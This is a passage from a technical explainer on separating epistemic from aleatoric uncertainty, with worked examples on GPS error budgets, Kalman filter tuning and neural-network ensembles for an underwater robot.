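Young calls a set of available probes an acquisition class. The example mainly shows that we can't say whether an uncertainty is reducible without naming one. This leads to a division into three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is still the part that would remain for someone who knew the hidden facts, but epistemic uncertainty is split in two according to where the data must come from. Sample-reducible uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the bay's average current, goes away with more data of the kind the system already collects. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the direction of the strait, goes away only if the system collects data from somewhere else or in another way.

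To measure these, let E be the present epistemic uncertainty about the outcome, E₁ the floor that would remain after unlimited data of the usual kind, and E₂ the floor with a wider set of probes:

Sample-reducible part = E − E₁

Mechanism-reducible part = E₁ − E₂

For the noiseless strait, E and E₁ are both 1 bit and E₂ is zero, so the whole bit is mechanism-reducible. If the wider set of probes cannot reach some hidden fact that affects the outcome, E₂ is above zero, and none of the three names covers the remainder. A builder should record it separately, because no purchase or trial on the list will remove it.

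The example also shows a conflict between how machine-learning researchers commonly measure epistemic uncertainty and how they define it. They measure it by mutual information, as in the split in bits described earlier, but define it as the part that goes away with more training data. Young traces this wording to Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper, which describes epistemic uncertainty as what can be "explained away given enough data". For the noiseless strait, the whole bit is epistemic according to the measure. But more training data from the bay never removes it, so according to the definition it would have to be aleatoric, even though the aleatoric term is zero. Theorem 3 states that no way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition in every problem. One counterexample is enough to prove this, but it doesn't show how often the conflict arises in practice.

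A builder may not know which case applies to a real system. Young offers a test for this. If the usual data carry no information about the hidden quantity, the expected epistemic term cannot fall as those data accumulate, so a statistically clear fall shows that they do carry some. The test detected a fall in all ten runs on a problem where the usual data were informative, and in none of ten runs on a problem where they weren't. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that the data don't help, because slow learning looks the same over a short run. The test also needs a trustworthy estimate of the epistemic term, which is hard to get unless the builder has listed the possible worlds in advance.

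### Replacing the two words

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose that machine learning researchers stop using the two terms. They find that researchers apply "aleatoric" to several different quantities, including noise in the training data, noise in the test data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training. These quantities generally differ, though they can coincide in special cases. For example, the tideless model of the current would have a predicted variance of 40 square metres however long it trained, while the real noise has a variance of 4.

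Their replacement starts from a decision and a loss, which is a number for how bad each action turns out to be. A system's uncertainty is the loss it expects from the action that looks best under its present belief. The reducible part is how much that loss is expected to fall after unlimited new data, and the irreducible part is the rest. Neither part has a value until someone specifies the loss, the learning method that turns data into forecasts, and the policy by which the system gathers data.

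The next table applies this to the noiseless strait. The robot forecasts the probability that the strait will carry it east, and its loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result.

| Where the robot gathers data | How it learns | Total | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay only | Separately for each water | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bay and strait | Separately for each water | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
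| 99 trips in the bay for each one in the strait | Pools all trips | 0.25 | Almost 0 | Almost 0.25 |

In the last row, the robot visits the strait regularly but learns almost nothing, because its method mixes those trips with 99 times as many from the bay and its forecast settles near one half. The measured uncertainty also depends on the loss. If the robot has orders to go round the strait whatever happens, the strait's direction doesn't affect its loss, so its uncertainty about the direction is zero by this measure.

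In both this account and Young's, calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without specifying which data the system will gather. Young keeps the word "epistemic" and assumes ideal Bayesian learning, while Bickford Smith and colleagues allow for learning methods that waste information, as real ones often do. Bickford Smith and colleagues also explain that the data-gathering policy stops mattering in the long run if the model includes the truth, updating is exactly Bayesian, and the data come from densely spaced points across the whole range of inputs. The robot that stays in the bay does not meet the last condition.

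Their definition is hard to apply because the expected fall depends on the true process that generates the data, which the system does not know, and because nobody has unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this and advise giving the split less emphasis in practice. They prefer to estimate how much a few more observations would reduce the expected loss, which is closer to the choice the robot faces each time it considers surfacing.

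### Is the ordinary distinction still useful?

Many engineers would answer that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty was only ever a useful modelling convenience. *aleatoric uncertainty is a skill issue*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a noise floor is a level of description that the modeller chooses, but accepts that the choice is often right. In its example, trying to learn away the thermal noise in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, would waste effort. Li and colleagues recommend finding out which uncertain parameters most influence a structure's estimated reliability, so that engineers can collect data on those first. To do this, engineers must already have decided which uncertainties more data would reduce.

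Some experiments support sorting. Gruber and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and others on active learning, in which a program chooses examples for people to label. Choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the program more than choosing at random or by total uncertainty, and adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. *JUCAL* adds that reducibility could make a good definition because people can check it by experiment, whereas definitions based on a model's internal probabilities rest more on mental constructs.

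Defenders can also object that hardly anyone uses the narrow definition that Theorem 3 applies to. When most people call epistemic uncertainty reducible, they mean that some data could reduce it in principle. Recent papers support this. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) lists better data, research, improved models and expert judgement as ways to reduce it. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on only the two ends of a curve. It calls the uncertainty in the middle epistemic and reducible, because observations there would remove it. That gap is much like the strait, and the paper applies both labels to its uncertainty without contradiction.

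Young anticipates the objection and replies that making it means giving up the definition as written. Whether uncertainty is "reducible by some data" depends on which probes are available, which is the point of the three-way division. If the set includes every conceivable probe, the definition only repeats the measure and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Young also argues that the narrow definition persists in software and test procedures, whatever people say they believe. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of their usual data. Some researchers validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used method has that shrinkage built into its formula.

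The reply is convincing about such tools, but it does not apply to every system that acts on epistemic uncertainty. An active-learning program that requests a label for the very example it is uncertain about is doing the equivalent of sailing into the strait. It would settle Young's noiseless case with one request, provided that its pool of examples included the strait and someone could supply the label. The mistake is to treat high epistemic uncertainty as a reason to repeat whatever measurement is available. A robot that did this would keep surfacing because of its uncertainty about unmapped rocks, and would drain its battery on fixes that could not reveal any.

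### The version of the claim that survives

For a given model, outcome to forecast and measure of uncertainty (variance or entropy), probing can reduce only epistemic uncertainty on average if a reading is linked to the outcome only through the model's unknown quantities and the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the readings that the model itself predicts, the expected aleatoric part stays the same, so any fall in total uncertainty comes from the epistemic part. None of Young's theorems contradicts this, since trips through the strait reduce the epistemic part and do not change the 0.47 bits of noise.

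Uncertainty can be epistemic and still be out of reach of every probe the system has, so the label alone is no reason to expect a probe to help. Aleatoric uncertainty may also not stay aleatoric. The next push of the current becomes a fact about the robot's position as soon as it has happened, and a tide table or a current meter might make part of it predictable beforehand. But a tide table changes the model, and a current meter adds a reading that the old model did not include, so in either case the builder has to sort the uncertainties again.

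The robot in the table can improve its estimates of its present position and the current's average strength by surfacing more often. The other epistemic uncertainties need different measures: a position fix at a surveyed point for the constant receiver error, sonar for the unmapped rock, and a trial trip for the untested water. If the builder can provide none of these before launch, the robot has to plan its route as though those uncertainties were chance, while allowing for a single hidden cause that can produce the same error on every trip.

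## What GPS readings can and cannot remove

The examples so far have treated a GPS fix as exact or given it a single error of known size. A real fix has errors from several sources, some of which stay nearly the same for many minutes. Repeating a fix therefore helps the robot much less than it would if the errors were independent from one reading to the next.

### How a receiver computes its position

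Each GPS satellite broadcasts a long code of ones and zeros, along with data about its clock and orbit. The code looks random, but a receiver can generate an identical copy. The receiver shifts its copy in time until it matches the incoming signal, and the size of the shift gives the distance to the satellite, as the US Bureau of Reclamation's *Global Positioning Systems* explains. The satellites orbit at 20,200 kilometres, so a signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to arrive. Because the signal travels at the speed of light, a timing error of one microsecond puts the measured distance off by 300 metres.

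The clock in an ordinary receiver is not accurate enough for this, so the receiver treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = dᵢ + b + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the true distance, b is the receiver's clock error converted to metres, and eᵢ is all other error. The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. It computes the position and clock error that best fit all the measurements. Only errors that differ between satellites move the computed position, because an error that affects every signal equally is absorbed into b.

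The position error also depends on where the satellites are in the sky. If they are bunched together, a small error in distance can shift the position a long way. The US Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020) gives a simple approximation:

position error = range error × dilution of precision

The range error is the error in the measured distance to a satellite. The dilution of precision is a number that software calculates from the satellites' directions. With all 24 satellites of the standard's basic constellation working, the horizontal value is 0.94 or lower in half of all cases and 1.25 or lower in 95 per cent. A range error of 3 metres would therefore typically give a horizontal error of about 2.8 metres. Waves that block satellites near the horizon would make the horizontal error larger. The robot has one advantage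 at the surface because, according to the standard, most receivers at sea can use the fact that they are at sea level.

### Where error enters

Satellite clocks drift, and satellites stray from their predicted orbits. Ground stations track both and upload new predictions, which become less accurate with age. The ionosphere, a layer of charged particles, delays the signal by an amount that depends on the sun and the time of day. The troposphere, the lowest part of the atmosphere, delays it further. Some of the signal bounces off water or a nearby object before reaching the antenna, an effect engineers call multipath. The receiver's electronics also add noise.

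The Department of Defense gives an illustrative error budget for a basic receiver that uses one frequency. The table groups its entries.

| Source | Range error, 95 per cent (m) |
|---|---|
| Satellite clock and orbit data | 2.1 just after an upload, 9.2 with the oldest data in normal use |
| Ionosphere, after a standard correction | 9.8 in calm conditions, 19.6 in disturbed ones |
| Troposphere | 3.9 |
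| Receiver noise | 2.9 |
| Reflected signals | 2.4 |
| Other | 3.3 |
| Total | 11.9 to 22.6 |

Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the total is less than the sum of the entries and the largest entry dominates. In calm conditions just after an upload, the ionosphere accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. The receiver entries describe equipment from the mid-1980s, and modern receivers have smaller errors.

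### What the official accuracy figures measure

The US government publishes several GPS accuracy figures that measure different things. *GPS Accuracy*, a page on its GPS website, explains that the government's commitments apply to the signals in space, not to anyone's receiver. The signal figures below come from that page, while the position standards and the 2018 figure come from the Department of Defense. The 2025 measurements come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025), which uses data from receivers at fixed, surveyed sites.

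| Figure | What it measures | Value, 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Signal commitment | Range error from the satellites and their ground control, averaged worldwide | 2.0 m or less |
| Signal on 20 April 2021 | The same | 0.643 m or less |
| Position standard, global average | Position error, leaving out the atmosphere, reflections and the receiver | 8 m horizontal, 13 m vertical |
| Position standard, worst site | The same | 15 m horizontal, 33 m vertical |
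| Well-designed receivers, 2018 | User's position error | 3 m horizontal, 5 m vertical |
| 26 sites, July to September 2025 | User's position error with GPS alone | 1.64 to 7.93 m horizontal, 2.65 to 6.70 m vertical |

The 8-metre standard leaves out several sources of error, yet the total error was below 8 metres at all 26 sites. This is because the standard is a minimum commitment, which GPS usually beats by a wide margin. The standard dates from 2020 and was still current in April 2026, according to the US Space Force briefing *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026).

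A robot with a small antenna just above the waves would probably do worse than the FAA's sites. *GPS Accuracy* puts smartphones at about 4.9 metres under open sky, but doesn't give the percentage of readings that fall within that distance. Errors on a bad day can also be much larger than a three-month figure suggests. Minneapolis had the best horizontal figure of the quarter, 1.64 metres, but its figure for 30 September, during a solar storm, was 4.81 metres. Honolulu's figure for that day was 14.09 metres.

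Each of these horizontal figures is the radius of a circle around the true position, but the robot's belief about its distance from the track has a standard deviation along one line. If the errors are bell-shaped and equally large in every direction, dividing the radius by 2.45 gives the standard deviation. Minneapolis's 1.64 metres becomes 0.7 metres, and Honolulu's 7.93 becomes 3.2.

### Why averaging stalls

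Suppose the robot ties up to a fixed mooring and averages its readings. If the errors in the readings were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of one reading and n is the number of readings. But the errors in satellite clocks, orbits and atmospheric corrections change slowly, so readings taken close together are not independent. *GPS Accuracy* gives a commitment that the signal's range error will change by no more than 6 millimetres a second, 95 per cent of the time. At that rate, the error would take nearly three minutes to change by a metre.

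To see the effect, split the error of each reading into a shared part B, which is the same in all n readings, and a fresh part that is independent each time. Let c be the fraction of the variance s² that comes from B. The shared part then has variance cs² and the fresh part has variance (1 − c)s². Averaging doesn't change the shared part, but it divides the variance of the fresh part by n:

variance of the average = s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

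The next table uses s = 3 metres and c = 0.8. These values are illustrative, not measurements.

| Readings averaged | Standard deviation if 80 per cent of the variance is shared (m) | Standard deviation if errors are independent (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2.69 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 2.68 | 0 |

However many of these readings the robot takes, they give no more information than 1.25 independent ones. The greater danger is overconfidence, because software that assumed independent errors would report a standard deviation of 0.3 metres after 100 readings, when the true value is nine times as large.

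Part of the error can persist for months. Between July and September 2025, the FAA recorded 11.3 million range errors for the satellite with code number 19, with an average of 0.95 metres and a standard deviation of 1.68 metres. If those errors had been independent with a mean of zero, their average would almost certainly have been within two millimetres of zero. The effect on a user's position would be smaller, because a receiver combines signals from several satellites and part of the error goes into its clock estimate.

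Spreading the readings out in time helps. *GPS Accuracy*, an article in the trade magazine GPS World, points out that the reported position of a stationary receiver wanders. As the satellites move and the ionosphere changes, readings hours apart have less error in common than readings a second apart, so c falls. A surveyor can leave a receiver in place all day, but the robot can't wait that long because it has work to do underwater.

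Carwehl and colleagues label the limited accuracy of GPS "aleatoric". The label fits the noise in the receiver's electronics, because the robot can't predict the next value of the noise, but averaging still reduces the uncertainty about position that this noise causes. Uncertainty about the shared error is epistemic, because that error has a definite value during the readings, but averaging over those few minutes can't reduce that uncertainty.

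### A drifting robot and the Kalman filter

Engineers often estimate a drifting robot's position with a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the position and correcting it with a new GPS reading. The filter gradually gives old readings less weight. A plain average would be misleading because the old readings describe places the robot has left.

Suppose the robot stays at the surface and drifts along a line. In each time step it drifts by a random amount with variance q = 1 m² and then takes a GPS reading whose error has variance r = 9 m². We assume for now that all the errors are independent. P is the variance of the robot's estimate of its position.

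1. Predict. The drift adds to the uncertainty, so the variance rises to M = P + q.
2. Correct. The filter moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards the new reading.

The filter sets K to minimize the new variance. The result is K = M/(M + r), the same weight as in the earlier formula for a single GPS reading, and the new variance is (1 − K)M, or Mr/(M + r). The robot therefore relies mostly on the reading when its estimate is uncertain, and moves the estimate only a little when it is more certain.

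If the robot starts with a standard deviation of 10 metres, so that P = 100 m², the filter gives these results:

| Reading | Variance before it, M (m²) | Weight on it, K | Variance after it, P (m²) | Standard deviation after it (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 101.00 | 0.92 | 8.26 | 2.87 |
| 2nd | 9.26 | 0.51 | 4.56 | 2.14 |
| 3rd | 5.56 | 0.38 | 3.44 | 1.85 |
| 5th | 3.97 | 0.31 | 2.76 | 1.66 |
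| 10th | 3.56 | 0.28 | 2.55 | 1.60 |
| Long run | 3.54 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 1.59 |

The first reading does most of the work. The variance levels off when each reading removes exactly as much as the drift adds, which here is 1 m². At that point, P is the same after every correction:

P = (P + q)r / (P + q + r)

Multiplying out and cancelling gives P² + qP − qr = 0. The positive solution is

P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

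With q = 1 and r = 9, P is (−1 + √37)/2, or 2.54 m². Its square root is 1.59 metres, which is the best the robot can do by staying at the surface and taking one reading per step.

If the receiver's error were a third as large, so that r was 1 m², the standard deviation would level off at 0.79 metres. If the robot kept the original receiver but took readings twice as often, the variance from drift between readings would halve and the standard deviation would level off at 1.37 metres. But readings taken closer together tend to share more of their error.

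Shared errors make this filter overconfident too. Suppose 80 per cent of the 9 m² variance comes from an offset that stays the same in every reading. The filter still reports a standard deviation of 1.59 metres because it assumes that the errors are independent. But its estimate gradually shifts by the whole offset, so the true standard deviation is about 2.9 metres. An engineer could make the reported uncertainty more realistic by adding the offset to the filter as a second unknown, but more readings would not separate the offset from the position.

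### Removing errors that a basic receiver treats as noise

A receiver that uses two frequencies can measure most of the ionospheric delay directly. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so it is 1.65 times as large on the GPS frequency L2 (1,227.60 MHz) as on L1 (1,575.42 MHz). If the distance measured on L2 is 6.5 metres longer than the distance measured on L1, the ionosphere added about 10 metres to the L1 distance, which the receiver can subtract.

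The subtraction combines the noise of two measurements. If both are equally noisy, the corrected distance has about three times the noise of L1 alone. The extra noise is often worth accepting, since the receiver can average out noise that is independent in each reading but not a slowly changing delay.

According to the Department of Defense, the part of the range error that depends on the receiver is typically 5.5 metres for a traditional single-frequency receiver and 1.6 metres for an advanced dual-frequency one, both at 95 per cent. This comparison understates the improvement, because the 1.6 metres includes the remaining ionospheric error but the 5.5 metres leaves out the ionosphere, which typically causes an error of 9.8 to 19.6 metres on one frequency.

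Mediate reported in April 2026 that civilian users had only one fully operational GPS signal, the original one on L1. The civil signal on L2 was healthy but pre-operational, which means people use it at their own risk. The satellites were still marking a third civil signal, L5, as unhealthy.

Another approach is to use a correction service such as the US Wide Area Augmentation System, which compares GPS measurements from receivers at surveyed points with their known positions. It works out corrections for the satellites' clocks and orbits and for the ionosphere, and broadcasts them from other satellites. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) gives the results for October to December 2025. All figures in the table are horizontal errors at 95 per cent.

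| Site | GPS alone (m) | With clock and orbit corrections (m) | With ionospheric corrections as well (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 2.14 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Merida, Mexico | 4.43 | 2.42 | 1.00 |
| Iqaluit, Arctic Canada | 3.53 | 3.53 | 1.37 |

The ionospheric corrections made a large difference at all three sites, while the clock and orbit corrections made no difference at Iqaluit. Neither type can remove reflections or noise at the user's antenna. With full corrections, the error was 0.59 metres at Memphis but 1.31 metres at Arcata, California, and the FAA attributes Arcata's poor result to the receiver. The robot would also have to be in an area the service covers.

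The most precise receivers measure the radio wave that carries the code as well as the code itself. The L1 wavelength is 19 centimetres, and a receiver can measure a small fraction of that. But every cycle of the wave looks the same, so the receiver also has to work out how many whole wavelengths lie between it and the satellite. That number is fixed but unknown, like the backup provider's success rate, and more measurements can narrow it down. Once the receiver has the right number, it only needs to count the changes. The robot, however, loses the signal each time it dives and has to find the number again when it surfaces. *GPS Accuracy* says that dual-frequency receivers, augmentation systems or both can give positions within a few centimetres in real time, and within millimetres over long periods. It does not give a separate figure for carrier-wave methods.

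Selective Availability is an even clearer case of an error that was noise only to some users. The US government used this GPS feature to deliberately degrade the civilian signal during the 1990s. The government knew exactly what error it was adding, but civilian users did not. A National Academies error budget from that period gives the resulting range error as 24 metres (one standard deviation) for civilians and zero for the military. This error made up 90 per cent of the variance in a typical civilian's range error. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000.

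Much of the error in a GPS reading is therefore epistemic. The clock and orbit errors and the atmospheric delays have definite values when the robot takes the reading, and another instrument or a correction service can estimate them. Reflections also depend on the exact shape of the surroundings, but the robot has no practical way to model moving waves, so it makes sense to treat reflections as chance. Noise in the electronics is the closest to pure chance. The floors of 2.68 and 1.59 metres in the examples apply to a particular receiver used in a particular way, and a builder can lower them by changing the receiver or how it is used.

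### What a fix tells a robot that dives again

The current pushes the robot as it descends, so the fix is already out of date when the robot reaches its working depth. If the current at that depth differs from the current at the surface, the robot's drift while taking readings may also be a poor guide to its drift below.

The robot can measure its average drift between two fixes more accurately than the error in each fix suggests, because any error the fixes share cancels when it subtracts one position from the other. With the illustrative values used for averaging, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.9 metres, compared with 4.2 metres if the errors were independent. This works best for fixes only a few minutes apart. The shared error remains when the robot compares its position with a rock's position on a chart, because the chart does not contain the same error.

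A better receiver helps most soon after the dive. Suppose the robot submerges with the position variance of 2.54 m² from the Kalman filter example, and drift adds 1 m² per step. After five steps, the standard deviation of its position is 2.7 metres, compared with 2.2 if the last fix had been perfect. After 100 steps, it is 10.1 metres, compared with 10.0. On a long dive, a better forecast of the current would help the robot far more than a better receiver.

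## Estimating the two parts while the system runs

The Kalman filter in the robot example needed two numbers before its first reading: the variance of the receiver's error (9 m²) and the variance that drift adds in each step (1 m²). Someone has to measure these. If they are wrong, the filter will still report a standard deviation, but the robot may surface too rarely or too often. The problem is harder for neural networks that recognise rocks or forecast currents. These networks learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, and no manufacturer's specification lists their error in water that their training examples didn't cover.

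### Calibrating a sensor against a reference

The most direct method is to put the sensor somewhere the right answer is already known. Suppose the builder fixes the GPS receiver to a surveyed point on a dock and takes 60 readings on each of five days. Within a day, the readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1.3 metres. The average errors for the five days are 3.5, −2.5, 2.9, −1.9 and 0.5 metres east. (These numbers are invented.)

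The scatter within a day is fresh noise. The daily averages have a standard deviation of 2.7 metres, which measures the slowly changing error that all the readings in a session share. The five-day average, 0.5 metres east, estimates the receiver's constant error. But the 300 readings contain only five independent samples of the slow error, so this estimate is uncertain by 2.7/√5, or 1.2 metres, and the constant error could easily be zero. A builder who stopped after the first day would have concluded that the receiver reads 3.5 metres too far east. Subtracting 3.5 metres would have made the average error larger on three of the other four days.

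A more accurate instrument can serve as the reference for a moving vehicle. *Benchmarking EMlog Calibration for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) compares seven ways of correcting a marine speed log against a more accurate Doppler log, and scores each by the root mean square of the remaining differences. That score combines constant and varying error, so a builder should also check the plain average of the differences.

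### Checking a filter by its prediction errors

The robot has no surveyed point at sea, but it can check its filter against every GPS reading. The difference between a reading and the filter's prediction of it is called the innovation. The innovation's variance should be S = M + r, where M is the variance of the predicted position and r is the variance of the receiver's error. For the robot that stays at the surface, S settles at 3.54 + 9 = 12.54 m². Dividing each squared innovation by S gives the normalized innovation squared, or NIS. With one coordinate, the NIS should average 1 if the filter's assumptions are right.

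*Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026) averages the NIS over a time window and tunes the noise assumed by an eel-like soft robot's filter until the average lies between two limits. For 100 readings of one coordinate, a correct filter's average falls between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95 per cent of cases. The table shows what this check would find for two mistakes in the surface robot's filter.

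| What is wrong | Average NIS | Standard deviation reported (m) | Typical true error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Drift adds 4 m² a step instead of 1 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 2.39 |
| 80 per cent of the receiver's error variance is a constant offset | 0.33 | 1.59 | 2.93 |

The check catches the stronger drift but is misleading about the constant offset. With the offset, the filter is badly overconfident, but an average of 0.33 makes it look too cautious. The readings fall close to the filter's predictions because both are shifted by the same offset. An engineer who responded by lowering the assumed receiver noise would make the overconfidence worse.

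*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) found the same combination in simulated drone tracking. The NIS averaged 0.55 when it should have averaged 3, yet the filter was overconfident about the drone's state. The paper attributes this to effects that a two-dimensional filter cannot represent. The overconfidence showed up in a second statistic, the normalized estimation error squared, which compares the filter's actual errors with its reported variance. For the robot with the constant offset, this statistic would average 3.4 instead of 1. Computing it requires the true position, which the builder has only in simulation or in a trial with a reference.

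The plain average of the innovations is also useful because it should be zero. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) tests whether it is zero over a sliding window to detect disturbances. If a steady current carried the robot 1 metre east in every step and the filter had no term for it, the readings would average 3.5 metres east of the predictions. A constant receiver offset would not shift the average.

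Many filters discard readings that are too far from the prediction, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual interpretation of the NIS is then wrong for the readings that remain. If the robot dropped every reading more than two standard deviations from the prediction, the NIS of the rest would average 0.77 instead of 1, even with a perfect filter.

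Filters can fail more badly when one reading fits several positions. A robot that navigates by comparing the seabed's depth with a chart may find the same depth in several places, but an ordinary filter describes the robot's position with a single bell curve. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) reports that published filters can be overconfident by several orders of magnitude when measurement noise is low. Conditions also change during a mission. *Adaptive Neural Unscented Kalman Filter* (2025) adjusts the assumed motion noise in real time, and it outperformed other filters on recordings from a real underwater vehicle.

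### What an ensemble of networks computes

A network that forecasts, say, the next minute's drift can also output a variance v. During training, the penalty for an error e is ½(ln v + e²/v). If errors are typically 3 metres, the penalty is 4.5 for v = 1, 1.6 for v = 9 and 2.3 for v = 81, so training pushes v towards 9. The learned v estimates the noise in data like the training data, but the penalty does not determine what v the network should output for unfamiliar water.

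Builders often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random initial weights. They estimate the aleatoric part from the uncertainty in each network's own predictions, and the epistemic part from how much the networks disagree. *JUCAL* compares aleatoric uncertainty to several doctors who all say they can't make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

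Suppose three networks examine one sonar image and estimate the probability that it shows a rock.

| Network | Probability of a rock, p | Variance, p(1 − p) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

The ensemble's forecast is the average probability, 0.6. Its total uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 as a variance, or 0.97 bits as an entropy. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the members' variances, 0.18, or of their entropies, 0.77 bits. Subtracting it from the total leaves an epistemic estimate of 0.06, or 0.20 bits. If all three networks had output 0.6, the forecast and the total would have been the same, but the epistemic estimate would have been zero.

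A Bayesian neural network estimates similar quantities by keeping a probability distribution over its weights, but computing that distribution exactly is rarely practical for large networks. Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with less computation. The method runs one network many times, switches off a different random set of units each time, and uses the variation in the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

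*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tests dropout on simple curves, using 15, 50 or 150 training points with a gap in the middle. It compares dropout with a Bayesian network and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can compute its uncertainty exactly in such problems. Uncertainty from both Bayesian methods rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's stayed about the same everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different initial weights restored much of the expected pattern, but required training several networks. These were toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. But *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) also reports that dropout underestimates epistemic uncertainty in practice and that researchers now generally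 rank it below ensembles.

### When the members agree but don't know

A deeper problem is that an ensemble's epistemic estimate can fall almost to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Young demonstrated this with the strait that carries the robot in its usual direction on 90 per cent of trips. The true epistemic uncertainty about the next trip stays at 0.368 nats (0.53 bits), however long the networks train on data from the bay. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The ensemble's epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end.

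The networks stopped disagreeing because they had all learned the best available forecast, which is that east and west are equally likely. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty faithfully, half the members would forecast east with 90 per cent probability and the other half would forecast west, but the training penalty is lowest when each network gives an even forecast. Young's Theorem 5 proves that disagreement goes to zero whenever training leads every network to the one best forecast. The early estimate of 0.231 was no more meaningful, since it came from the random initial weights.

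The members of an ensemble can also disagree too much. Suppose each member forecasts drift as a weighted sum of the wind and the tide, and all the training data come from times with no tide. Training never changes the tide's weight, so each member keeps the random weight it started with. When the tide runs, how much the members disagree depends on how widely the programmer spread those initial weights.

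Theorem 6 gives the size of this error for linear models with more weights than data points. If the initial weights have standard deviation α, and the modeller's belief about the true weights has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct epistemic variance. An initial spread ten times too wide makes the estimate 100 times too large. In Young's test, with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 ensemble members, the measured variance was typically within 2 per cent of the formula's value. Practical ensembles fall between the cases the two theorems cover, because builders stop training early and use nonlinear networks.

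*JUCAL* lists other settings that affect disagreement, including the learning rate and whether each member is trained on all the data. Builders usually choose these settings for accuracy, without considering the epistemic estimate. *JUCAL* corrects for this by adjusting two constants on data held back from training. One constant makes every member more or less confident, and the other stretches or shrinks the disagreement between them. Doubling the second constant in the sonar example would change the three probabilities from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.98, 0.56 and 0.09, and raise the epistemic variance from 0.06 to 0.13. On text-classification tasks, the adjustment reduced the logarithmic penalty by up to 15 per cent compared with the best existing calibration methods.

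However, held-back data from the bay would not help with the strait. The robot goes east half the time when averaged over both possibilities, so the even forecast is already well calibrated and a calibration test would show no error to correct.

### Limits of small ensembles

A small ensemble can't produce some combinations of the two estimates. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) identified which ones in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose the ensemble's average probability of a rock is 5 per cent, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.29 bits. All of that could be epistemic if one member in 20 gave a probability of 100 per cent and the rest gave 0. With three members, disagreement is greatest when two give 0 and the third gives 15 per cent, and the third member's uncertainty then counts as aleatoric.

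| Members | Lowest possible aleatoric estimate (bits) | Highest possible epistemic estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.29 |

An ensemble of three or five would therefore label most of this uncertainty aleatoric, whatever its source. Christensen and colleagues find that the restriction applies only where the aleatoric estimate is at most 1/N bits for N members, so it matters most for confident forecasts. They prove where the boundary lies for two possible outcomes, and for more than two they rely on a conjecture that their simulations support.

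Christensen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million weights. The epistemic share of the total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20 per cent for the largest, and rose as the ensemble gained members. Larger networks are more confident, which puts more of their forecasts near the boundary, but Christensen and colleagues say this is only one cause of the fall. A robot that treated a low epistemic share as a reason not to probe could probe less simply because its builder had installed a larger network.

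Even when computed correctly, the epistemic term may poorly predict the effect of more data. This term, the mutual information (known in machine learning as the BALD score), was 0.28 bits for the backup service before any test calls. If the service's true success rate is 99 per cent, unlimited testing would lower the entropy of the next result from 1.00 bit to 0.08, a fall of 0.92. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the entropy would stay at 1.00 bit.

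In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues found such errors with simple models, and the errors shrank as data accumulated. In some earlier experiments by other researchers, it would have been more accurate to assume that all the uncertainty would disappear. The score is still useful for choosing training data. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest this is because it better predicts how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more when choosing one observation at a time.

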